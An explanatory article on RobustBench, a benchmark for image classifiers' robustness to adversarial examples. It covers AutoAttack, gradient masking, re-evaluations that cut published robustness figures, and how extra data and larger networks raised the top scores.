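# RobustBench: what standardized testing showed about defenses against adversarial examples

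## How RobustBench measures robustness

RobustBench is a public benchmark for image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "frog" or "truck". It measures how often a classifier stays correct when someone slightly alters the picture to cause a mistake. An altered picture that the classifier gets wrong, but that a person would still label the same way, is called an adversarial example. Networks with standard training have almost no resistance to these alterations. RobustBench lists one such network for comparison, which classifies 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly but 0% once an attacker can alter them.

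Thousands of papers deal with adversarial examples, but for a long time their results were hard to trust. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built *RobustBench* (2020) because it was often unclear which defenses worked and which only made the usual attacks fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues describe how teams often test their defenses only against fairly weak attacks, and a stronger attack then promptly breaks them.

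### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. RobustBench assumes that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and must keep changes within a fixed budget, ε.

A picture is represented as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each color value of each pixel. The attacker adds a second list, δ. The attack succeeds if δ is within the budget and the classifier's top class for x + δ is no longer the true one. An ℓ∞ budget of ε limits the size of each entry of δ to at most ε, while an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of δ.

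The main test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Image files usually store a color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each of an image's 3,072 values up or down by up to eight steps. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could instead move a single value by half its range, or move all of them equally by little more than two steps.

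Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that changes within them should not alter the true label. They acknowledge that resisting such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Physical-world attacks look quite different, and a good score does not mean a model is safe to deploy.

### Why every score is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under *every* allowed change, which is hard to compute exactly. Even if an attacker could change brightness only in whole steps, each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph would have 17 options, giving about 10^3,780 versions of the image. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

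So in practice testers attack the classifier and count the images it still classifies correctly. If an attack finds an adversarial example for an image, the classifier is not robust on that image. If it finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have missed it. The count can therefore be too high but never too low, and a weak attack makes the defense look more robust than it is. This can happen through an honest mistake, such as picking a poor step size or stopping the attack too early.

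Researchers can also establish a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for particular images, that no allowed change alters the network's answer. This bound is usually very loose unless the designers trained the network with such proofs in mind. One small network on the RobustBench list has a proven lower bound of 32.24% and an upper bound of 32.64% from attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. Lower bounds would provide little information about the large networks near the top of the list, and RobustBench reports only upper bounds.

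### PGD and adversarial training

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works by raising the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image (the direction in which small changes raise the loss fastest) and moves the image a fixed distance in that direction. If the new image exceeds the budget, the attacker replaces it with the nearest allowed image. For ℓ∞ budgets, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every color value by the same amount, up or down.

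Madry and colleagues made a defense out of this attack in 2018. In adversarial training, one runs PGD against the network in its current state, adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the resulting images, and repeats this throughout training. In symbols, ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, while adversarial training looks for weights that make the average of the *worst* loss within the budget small:

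min over weights of the average over images of [ max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

where y is the true label. The inner maximum is as intractable as before, and PGD only approximates it. The method works anyway. Madry and colleagues' network keeps 44.04% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 list, against 0% for standard training, though its clean accuracy is several points lower at 87.14%. In 2020 adversarial training was one of the few defenses that nobody had broken.

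### AutoAttack, step by step

RobustBench needs an attack that is strong against many different models without being tuned to each one. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed, which saves a lot of time on weak models. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

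AutoAttack begins with APGD, short for Auto-PGD, which removes the need to choose a step size. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks whether to halve the step at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point so far. The search is therefore broad early on and finer later. Each move also carries over part of the previous one, a technique called momentum.

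The first run of APGD uses cross-entropy, and cross-entropy has a weakness. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i

where z_y and p_y are the logit and probability of the correct class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole expression nearly vanishes.

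Suppose there are three classes with logits (5, 3, 1) and the first is correct. Its probability is about 0.87, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decision on any image, so its adversarial examples stay the same. But the probability of the runner-up is now about 10^−87, far below the smallest number that single-precision arithmetic can represent. The computer stores it as zero, stores p_y as 1, and returns a gradient of zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it could still follow a tiny gradient, but a gradient of zero gives it no direction. This is a case of gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the attacker even though the adversarial examples still exist.

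Croce and Hein therefore introduced another loss, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits (5, 3, 1), the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For (500, 300, 100), it is −200/400, also −0.5, because the common factor of 100 cancels. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

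AutoAttack's second run of APGD uses a targeted variant, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (highest logit − average of third- and fourth-highest logits)

The denominator has to change because the old one would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image when the attack targets the third-ranked class, leaving no gradient to follow. The attack tries nine target classes in turn. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, and the nine highest-scoring wrong classes on larger datasets.

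Changing the loss strengthened the attack much more than changing the step rule did. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, Croce and Hein found an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the best standard setting of PGD on cross-entropy, and 54.00% with APGD on the same loss. Switching APGD to the plain DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

The next attack is a targeted version of FAB, which searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary into another class, rather than raising a loss within the budget. The attack succeeds if that change fits the budget. FAB also tries nine target classes, which keeps the amount of computation manageable on datasets with many classes.

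The final attack, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), is a black-box attack. It uses the classifier's outputs but no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. It searches randomly, changing square patches at random positions while keeping the total change near the budget's limit, and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a wrong answer. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

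A network from Atzmon and colleagues (2019) is a good illustration of why the sequence needs all this variety. Its clean accuracy is 81.30%. Croce and Hein ran each attack on it separately, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, just under 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy of the Atzmon network |
|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 79.67% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 41.16% |
| FAB, targeted | 40.73% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% |
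| All four together | 40.22% |

The network looks very robust when attacked using cross-entropy alone, because of the scale of its logits. When Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD on it, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective. Someone who downloaded the network and ran a standard attack could easily have concluded that its robust accuracy was 80%. Atzmon and colleagues largely or entirely avoided this error, since they had reported 43.17%. The bottom row is half a point below the result of the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

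### Which models may enter

A defense can pass a fixed test such as AutoAttack without being robust. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini compares this to a cipher that shifts the alphabet. Each time somebody cracks it, the defender picks a new shift, which stops the old attack but makes the cipher no safer. Carlini concludes that evaluators have to attack a defense afresh once its design is final. An attack designed this way for a particular defense is called an adaptive attack, and AutoAttack isn't one.

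RobustBench's main answer is to exclude the kinds of model on which standard attacks most often go wrong. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

- The classifier must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. Some defenses round the input to a few coarse levels, so that a small change usually has no effect at all and the gradient is zero. The attacker then has to fall back on gradient-free methods, which are weaker, or on substitutes for the gradient that are hard to standardize.
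- It must contain no randomness. A randomized model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. The noise also spoils the attacker's gradient estimates, and averaging over many runs does not always repair them.
- It must not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive, and testing these defenses usually takes losses made by hand for each case.

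These rules are a policy choice more than a limit of the attack code. *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) has a separate version for randomized models, which averages gradients over 20 runs. Croce and colleagues preferred a smaller list with reliable numbers to an open one with inflated numbers. They admit that this could bias the field by discouraging research on the excluded designs, and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests for those designs appear. The policy seems reasonable for a leaderboard, but it means that a defense's absence from RobustBench is not evidence against it.

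Entrants must also have a public paper and submit the trained network so that the maintainers can run the evaluation themselves. With the entrants' permission, the maintainers add the network to the Model Zoo, a collection that anyone can download for other experiments.

### The leaderboards

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, each have a leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. CIFAR-10 also has one for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, has one for ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. Its usual test set of 50,000 images would take too long to attack, so RobustBench uses a fixed random sample of 5,000.

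Separate leaderboards for all three datasets cover common corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression, with no attacker involved. The score is the average accuracy over 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, so it measures typical rather than worst-case performance.

Each entry on the adversarial boards has two robust accuracies. The first comes from AutoAttack. The second, "best known robust accuracy", is the lowest figure that AutoAttack or any other valid attack has produced, and outsiders may submit their own. Every attack gives an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is the most informative. The difference between the two is often trivial. For example, a later attack called MALT lowered the top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. But the difference can affect the ranking. On the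 CIFAR-10 board of April 2026, the model with the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, ranked second because another attack had reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

RobustBench also flags results that may be too high. An attacker with gradients has more information than one without, and should do at least as well. If Square Attack still lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (about 20 images on CIFAR-10) after the gradient-based attacks have finished, something is probably wrong with the gradients. The leaderboard then marks the entry as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers try adaptive attacks and invite others to do so. Croce and colleagues added the warning after Square Attack lowered one model's robust accuracy by more than ten points and a longer run lowered it by another eleven. The warning depends on Square Attack succeeding, so a defense that stops all four attacks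 will not trigger it.

A full evaluation is slow but feasible on a single graphics processor. It took 11.8 hours on a V100 for a WideResNet-28-10, a common mid-sized network with 28 layers. AutoAttack's starting points and Square Attack's patches are random, so Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four random seeds. The average robust accuracy was 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points, or between one and two images. A model's score therefore depends very little on chance. But four runs of the same attack can all miss the same adversarial examples, so their close agreement doesn't show how far the score lies above the true robust accuracy.

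## Published defenses measured again

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack together with a large test of existing defenses. They attacked more than 50 models from 35 papers, all with the same settings. They used the original networks where possible and otherwise retrained them with the authors' code. Several authors did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so the sample may make the field's defenses look slightly stronger than they were.

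Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the figure in the original paper for all but one of the 49 models without randomness. The gap was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. Some of the smaller gaps may not be meaningful, since a few papers had used only part of the test set. The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, with a published figure of 52.81% and an AutoAttack result of 52.84%. They had run a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. For randomized defenses, AutoAttack's figure was lower in all nine comparisons, and by more than 10 points in seven.

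### How the ranking changed

The papers overstated their results by different amounts, so the ranking changed when the defenses were measured again. The study included 25 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The five highest published figures came from Zhang and Xu, Wang and Zhang (with two models), Carmon and colleagues, and Zhang and Wang. The table compares these five models with the 2018 adversarial training of Madry and colleagues.

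| Model | Published | AutoAttack | Rank by published figure | Rank by AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang, model A | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 |
| Wang and Zhang, model B | 58.6% | 29.35% | 5 | 21 |
| Madry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17 | 10 |

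Only Carmon and colleagues' model stayed above the 2018 baseline. In all, 16 models had a higher published figure than Madry and colleagues' network, but seven of them were less robust than it when measured again. Someone reading the papers in early 2020 would have seen steady progress, but much of that progress was not real.

Peer review had not caught the problem in Wang and Zhang's paper, published at ICCV 2019, or in Zhang and Wang's, published at NeurIPS 2019. Zhang and Xu's paper, which had the highest figure, was rejected by ICLR 2020. All three are leading conferences.

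Three of the 25 models had almost no robustness. Robust accuracy fell from 32.32% to 0.28% for Mustafa and colleagues' network, and from 15.5% to 0.26% for Chan and colleagues'. It fell from 31.4% to zero for a network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss but without adversarial training. The largest drop in the study, from 64.25% to zero, was for a model by Taghanaki and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

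### Why the original tests failed

Croce and Hein also recorded the results of individual attacks, which help explain the errors. The next table shows robust accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy, plain DLR and targeted DLR losses.

| Model | Published | Cross-entropy | Plain DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Wang and Zhang, model A | 66.9% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% |
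| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Wang and Zhang, model B | 58.6% | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Madry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |

For the four models that dropped furthest in this table, the cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy no further than the attacks in the original papers had. The original figures are close to what a competent cross-entropy attack gives, so the teams did not necessarily run their attacks badly. These networks look strong under that loss. Switching to DLR lowers measured accuracy by 15 to 33 points, although a little of this may come from the extra random starts in the DLR runs. Targeting particular wrong classes lowers it by another 7 to 12 points. For the Carmon and Madry networks, the three attacks agree to within about two points. Wide disagreement between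 attacks is therefore a useful warning sign, and it is easy to check for.

Pang and colleagues' network is the extreme case. Cross-entropy left its robust accuracy at 89.48%, while targeted DLR reduced it to zero. The networks of Mustafa and Chan failed differently. Cross-entropy alone lowered them to 8.16% and 2.06%, far below the published figures, so the original attacks were probably just too weak. (Croce and Hein had to retrain Chan's network, so that comparison is less exact.)

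Run alone on the 49 models, targeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in 45 cases, targeted FAB in 39, cross-entropy in 21 and Square Attack in 17. On its worst model, cross-entropy was 89 points behind the best single attack, Square Attack 70 and targeted FAB 59. Targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind. Square Attack had its best results on MNIST, where it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all nine models.

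### Defenses on which AutoAttack scored too high

AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds, so they can be too high, like the ones they replaced. One MNIST network allows a direct check because it was trained for provable robustness. Its published figure was 96.38%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%. The proven lower bound is 93.32%, so AutoAttack's figure was at most 0.64 points too high.

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of a few other defenses by much more. One of them, by Xiao and colleagues, uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the network's output jumps, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby. Xiao and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The two APGD attacks gave 39.99% and 32.34%, FAB found no adversarial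 examples, and Square Attack gave 20.44%. The four together gave 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, which lowered the figure to 7.40%. This case led them to add the leaderboard's warning flag.

Kang and colleagues took an already robust network and added a neural ODE block, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation numerically. RobustBench lists the modified network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 71.28%, almost five points above the original network's 66.56%. A transfer attack, which used adversarial examples made against the original network, lowered the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, eliminating the apparent gain.

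MeanSparse is a more recent case. It adds an operator to a finished network that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, so that small disturbances get lost. The gradient gets lost as well. The remedy is an old technique called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the network with the real operator, but substitutes a smooth function for it when computing the gradient. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 boards include three networks with MeanSparse:

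| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seems to add one to two points to each of the three networks under AutoAttack, but under BPDA all three networks with MeanSparse score below the originals. This removes the evidence that MeanSparse helps. It doesn't prove that MeanSparse does harm, because the originals' scores are also upper bounds and could still fall.

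All three defenses contain a component that makes the gradient less informative, and each stronger attack bypassed it. Repeated Square Attack used no gradients, the transfer attack took gradients from a network without the component, and BPDA replaced the component with something smooth. None of these methods was new or unusual. Someone only had to examine how each defense worked and choose a suitable attack, which a fixed sequence of attacks cannot do.

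RobustBench marks the k-winners-take-all and Kang entries as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse ones. A likely reason is that Square Attack is a weak substitute for gradient-based attacks on strong networks. On Carmon and colleagues' model, it left accuracy seven points higher than targeted DLR did. An error of two or three points is smaller than that gap, so it can fail to trigger the warning.

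Errors this large seem rare on the leaderboard. Of the 99 entries on the CIFAR-10 list of April 2026, only four have a best known accuracy more than half a percentage point below the accuracy AutoAttack measured: Xiao's network, Kang's, and the two with MeanSparse. But for most of the others, the list shows no lower figure from another attack, and it is hard to tell how many people have tried to find one.

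### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues made the strongest case for adaptive attacks in 2020, when they broke thirteen published defenses. Many of the teams behind such defenses had tried adaptive attacks on their own work and still missed the adversarial examples. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

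On this view, designers will keep whatever raises their score on a leaderboard with a fixed attack, and some of that will be gradient masking. Even when AutoAttack greatly lowers a defense's reported robust accuracy, the new figure may still be too high. AutoAttack left k-winners-take-all with 18.50% robust accuracy, but RobustBench's note on the defense mentions an adaptive evaluation that left 0.16% on a different network, which combined the same defense with adversarial training. A reader who saw only the 18.50% might have concluded that the defense provided some robustness.

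Croce and colleagues reply that the two kinds of test complement each other. Adaptive attacks take time and expertise, and the results depend on who carries them out. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on evaluations from outsiders and received too few to give a picture of the field. A standard test at least evaluates every model the same way, and adaptive attacks can then correct the result. Croce and Hein had likewise proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense, not as the best possible attack.

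The reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

The 2020 study exposed 13 large overstatements without using any knowledge of the individual defenses, but the cases it left open needed a person to study one design at a time. Even getting a published defense to run can be hard. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code and could run the defenses from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. RobustBench avoids this problem by collecting the trained networks themselves. AI agents can do part of the work of adapting attacks to individual defenses. In the July 2025 version of the 211-paper study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that their best ensemble of agents broke 37% of real-world defenses and 87% of versions simplified for teaching. Today's models are much stronger.

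### What newer attacks change

Newer attacks have barely changed the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks. On the CIFAR-100 board, the MALT attack's largest effect was to lower one model's score from 38.83% to 38.77%. On the CIFAR-10 board, several teams tested their own models with AutoAttack plus an attack called MultiTargeted, which changed the scores by at most 0.13 points.

How an attack is programmed can matter far more than which strong attack is chosen. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, describes AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks. Each attack gets the same number of passes through the network and is scored on how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks combined. APGD was among the best, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% with one public library's code and 26% with another's. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps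 to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A team could choose a strong attack and still badly overestimate a model's robustness because of the code it used, which is a good argument for having one group run the same code on every model.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough challenge to AutoAttack. Its attacks search for the smallest successful change to each image, which gives robust accuracy at every budget at once. An algorithm chose the ensemble of attacks that worked best on 17 networks, and the researchers tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each. Their largest ensemble was on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ budgets and 1.5 points stronger at the ℓ2 budgets.

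The ℓ2 result is probably not much of a problem for RobustBench's ℓ2 board. None of the 13 networks was trained specifically against ℓ2 changes, and the largest gains came on ImageNet, for which RobustBench has no ℓ2 board. The other group of networks included four CIFAR-10 models with ℓ2 training, the kind the board ranks. On those, the new ensemble's results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's.

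Scionis and colleagues also found that a model's rank depends on the perturbation budget, which is a bigger problem for single-budget leaderboards than their other finding. When they repeated the AutoAttack ranking at different budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. Some movement is inevitable, because a ranking at a budget near zero is a ranking by clean accuracy. Still, the model ranked first at 8/255 may not be first at 4/255 or 16/255. Unlike AutoAttack, their own method uses only gradient-based attacks, so it could badly overrate a defense like k-winners-take-all.

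### Whether the attacks are realistic

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection. They argue that AutoAttack is too strong, because its changes of 8/255 are so easy to detect that they would rarely succeed in practice. Their detector computes the Fourier transform of an image, which breaks it into coarse and fine patterns, and passes the result to a simple classifier trained to separate attacked images from clean ones. They count an attack as successful only if it fools the network and gets past the detector.

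On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an undefended network on every image. One version of the detector caught all the altered images in the test, but it also rejected some clean ones. Two older attacks that look for very small changes, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, got past the same detector 53% and 43% of the time, and it did little better than guessing on them.

Lorenz and colleagues also argue that results on tiny images don't carry over to larger ones. With ImageNet pictures reduced to 32, 64 and 128 pixels across, the share of AutoAttack images that both fooled the network and escaped the detector fell from 11% to 4.33% and then 0.67%. The attack fooled the network on every image at all three sizes, so the share fell only because the changes were easier to detect in larger images. With a budget of 4/255, which RobustBench uses for ImageNet, 17% of the attacked 128-pixel images escaped the detector,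 instead of 0.67%.

The main weakness of this argument is that none of the attacks were designed to avoid the detector. An attacker who knew the whole system would look for changes that fool both the network and the detector. Detectors have a poor record against such attacks. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. Detectors need adaptive testing as much as other defenses do. The experiments also used networks without adversarial training, so they don't show whether the detector would work as well on attacks against the robust networks on the leaderboard.

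Croce and colleagues claim only that resistance to these small changes is necessary for robustness. A network that mislabels a frog after a change no person would care about is flawed, even if a filter would have stopped the picture. The objection is stronger against people who use a CIFAR-10 score to predict how a deployed system would fare against real attackers.

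## What raised the scores: more images, larger networks and training details

Many of the early gains disappeared when defenses were tested with AutoAttack, but the remaining progress is large. The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard rose from 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' 2018 network to 73.71% in 2024.

### The record since 2018

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues introduced a new loss called TRADES:

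loss(x, y) + β · [ max over allowed δ of KL(prediction on x + δ, prediction on x) ]

The first term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. KL measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, so the second term penalizes the network if an allowed change to the image alters its predictions. A larger β favors stability over clean accuracy.

The same year, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 pictures from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, had an ordinary classifier label them, and added them to the training data.

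*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) combined TRADES and extra data with a network seven times as large and several small changes to training. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) added CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 50 million images from a diffusion model, which produces pictures by gradually removing noise, instead of extra photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used up to 300 million generated images and a still larger network.

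| Model | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | WideResNet (depth-width) | Added images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | 34-10 | none |
| TRADES, 2019 | 53.08% | 84.92% | 34-10 | none |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | 28-10 | 500,000 real |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | 70-16 | real |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | 70-16 | real |
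| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | 70-16 | 50 million generated |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 94-16 | 300 million generated |

The last of these still ranked first on the RobustBench list of April 2026, which had no entry newer than 2024. At least one paper outside the list claims a higher score. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Kai Wang (2026) replaced the final layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network and reports that robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. I would not count this as a new record yet, because Wang used a different set of attacks and acknowledges that the new layer obscures gradients. MeanSparse also seemed to improve the same network until someone attacked it with BPDA.

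The best robust accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard also rose, from 38.14% in 2021 to the 62.12% listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares RobustBench's models with ordinary ones. The leading model is a Swin-L, a transformer network, with MeanSparse added, so its score may be somewhat too high. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for a Swin-L without MeanSparse on a sample of 1,000 images, so most of the rise doesn't depend on MeanSparse.

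### More images

Extra images made the largest difference in the like-for-like comparisons. When Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16, extra images raised its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. For a WideResNet-28-10 with plain adversarial training, they raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%.

The added images have to be relevant. Gowal and colleagues ranked the Tiny Images pictures by how confidently a classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class, and kept the highest-ranked ones. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 pictures, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. Lower-ranked pictures are less likely to show any of the ten classes.

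A generator can keep producing training images of each class when real ones run out. For a WideResNet-28-10, Rebuffi and colleagues report robust accuracy of 54.44% with no added images and 60.73% with a million generated ones, though some of the gain may come from CutMix. Wang and colleagues reached 67.31% on the same architecture with 20 million generated images.

The number of images can't explain all of that last jump. Another RobustBench entry, from the 2021 paper *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used 100 million images on the same architecture and scored only 63.38%. It had to rely on older image generators, though its training method also differed in other ways. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of image quality more directly by keeping the number of training images at one million and changing how the diffusion model generated them. The method that produced better images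 raised both clean and robust accuracy.

Generated images can help even when the generator learns only from the classifier's own training set, as it did for CIFAR-100 in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. This is probably because adversarial training overfits badly when it sees the same 50,000 pictures repeatedly, and generated images supply fresh variations. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on generated images alone. It reached 71.7%, a point above Wang and colleagues' best network, which was also trained on real images.

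Without added images of either kind, progress has been slow. The best entry for which RobustBench notes no added images scores 58.09%, less than a point above Gowal and colleagues' 57.14% from 2020. The newer network is smaller than the one that scored 57.14%, and it beats Gowal and colleagues' network of its own size by 1.27 points. Rebuffi and colleagues' *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports a gain of 2.87 points over Gowal and colleagues without external data. That brings the score to about 60%, higher than the leaderboard shows for this category. The overall record rose more, by almost eight points between 2020 and 2024.

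### Larger networks

Two teams tested several network sizes with the same number of generated images, which gives a fairly clean view of the effect of size:

| Network | 1 million images (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 100 million images (*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*) |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% |

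Going from the smallest network to the largest adds about 7.5 points in both columns, compared with only two or three for going from one million images to 100 million. But returns diminish with network size too, since with a million images, a WideResNet-106-16 reached 64.58%, 0.38 points above the WideResNet-70-16.

A larger network can also waste computation. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that Wang and colleagues' 267-million-weight network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount, they trained a 79-million-weight network on more images and reached 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger network.

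### Training details

Gowal and colleagues changed one thing at a time, starting from a WideResNet-28-10 with plain adversarial training. The next table shows how each change affected robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With extra data |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
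| Larger network (WideResNet-46-20) | +2.44 | +2.73 |
| Smooth (cosine) learning-rate schedule instead of sudden drops | −3.31 | −0.54 |
| No weight decay | −5.06 | not reported |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average for testing. An activation function is the simple curve a network applies to its internal values. SiLU is a smooth version of the more common ReLU. Weight decay pulls all the weights toward zero at each step. Ten repetitions of the baseline varied by about a quarter of a point, so the smallest effects in the table are only somewhat larger than the noise.

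The most routine training settings have the largest effects. Leaving out weight decay would lower a model's score by more than four times as much as TRADES could raise it.

In 2020, Rice and colleagues showed that past a certain point, more adversarial training makes a network less robust on new images, a problem called robust overfitting. They found that plain adversarial training does about as well as TRADES if it is stopped early. But when Gowal and colleagues used early stopping for both methods, TRADES still led by about a point.

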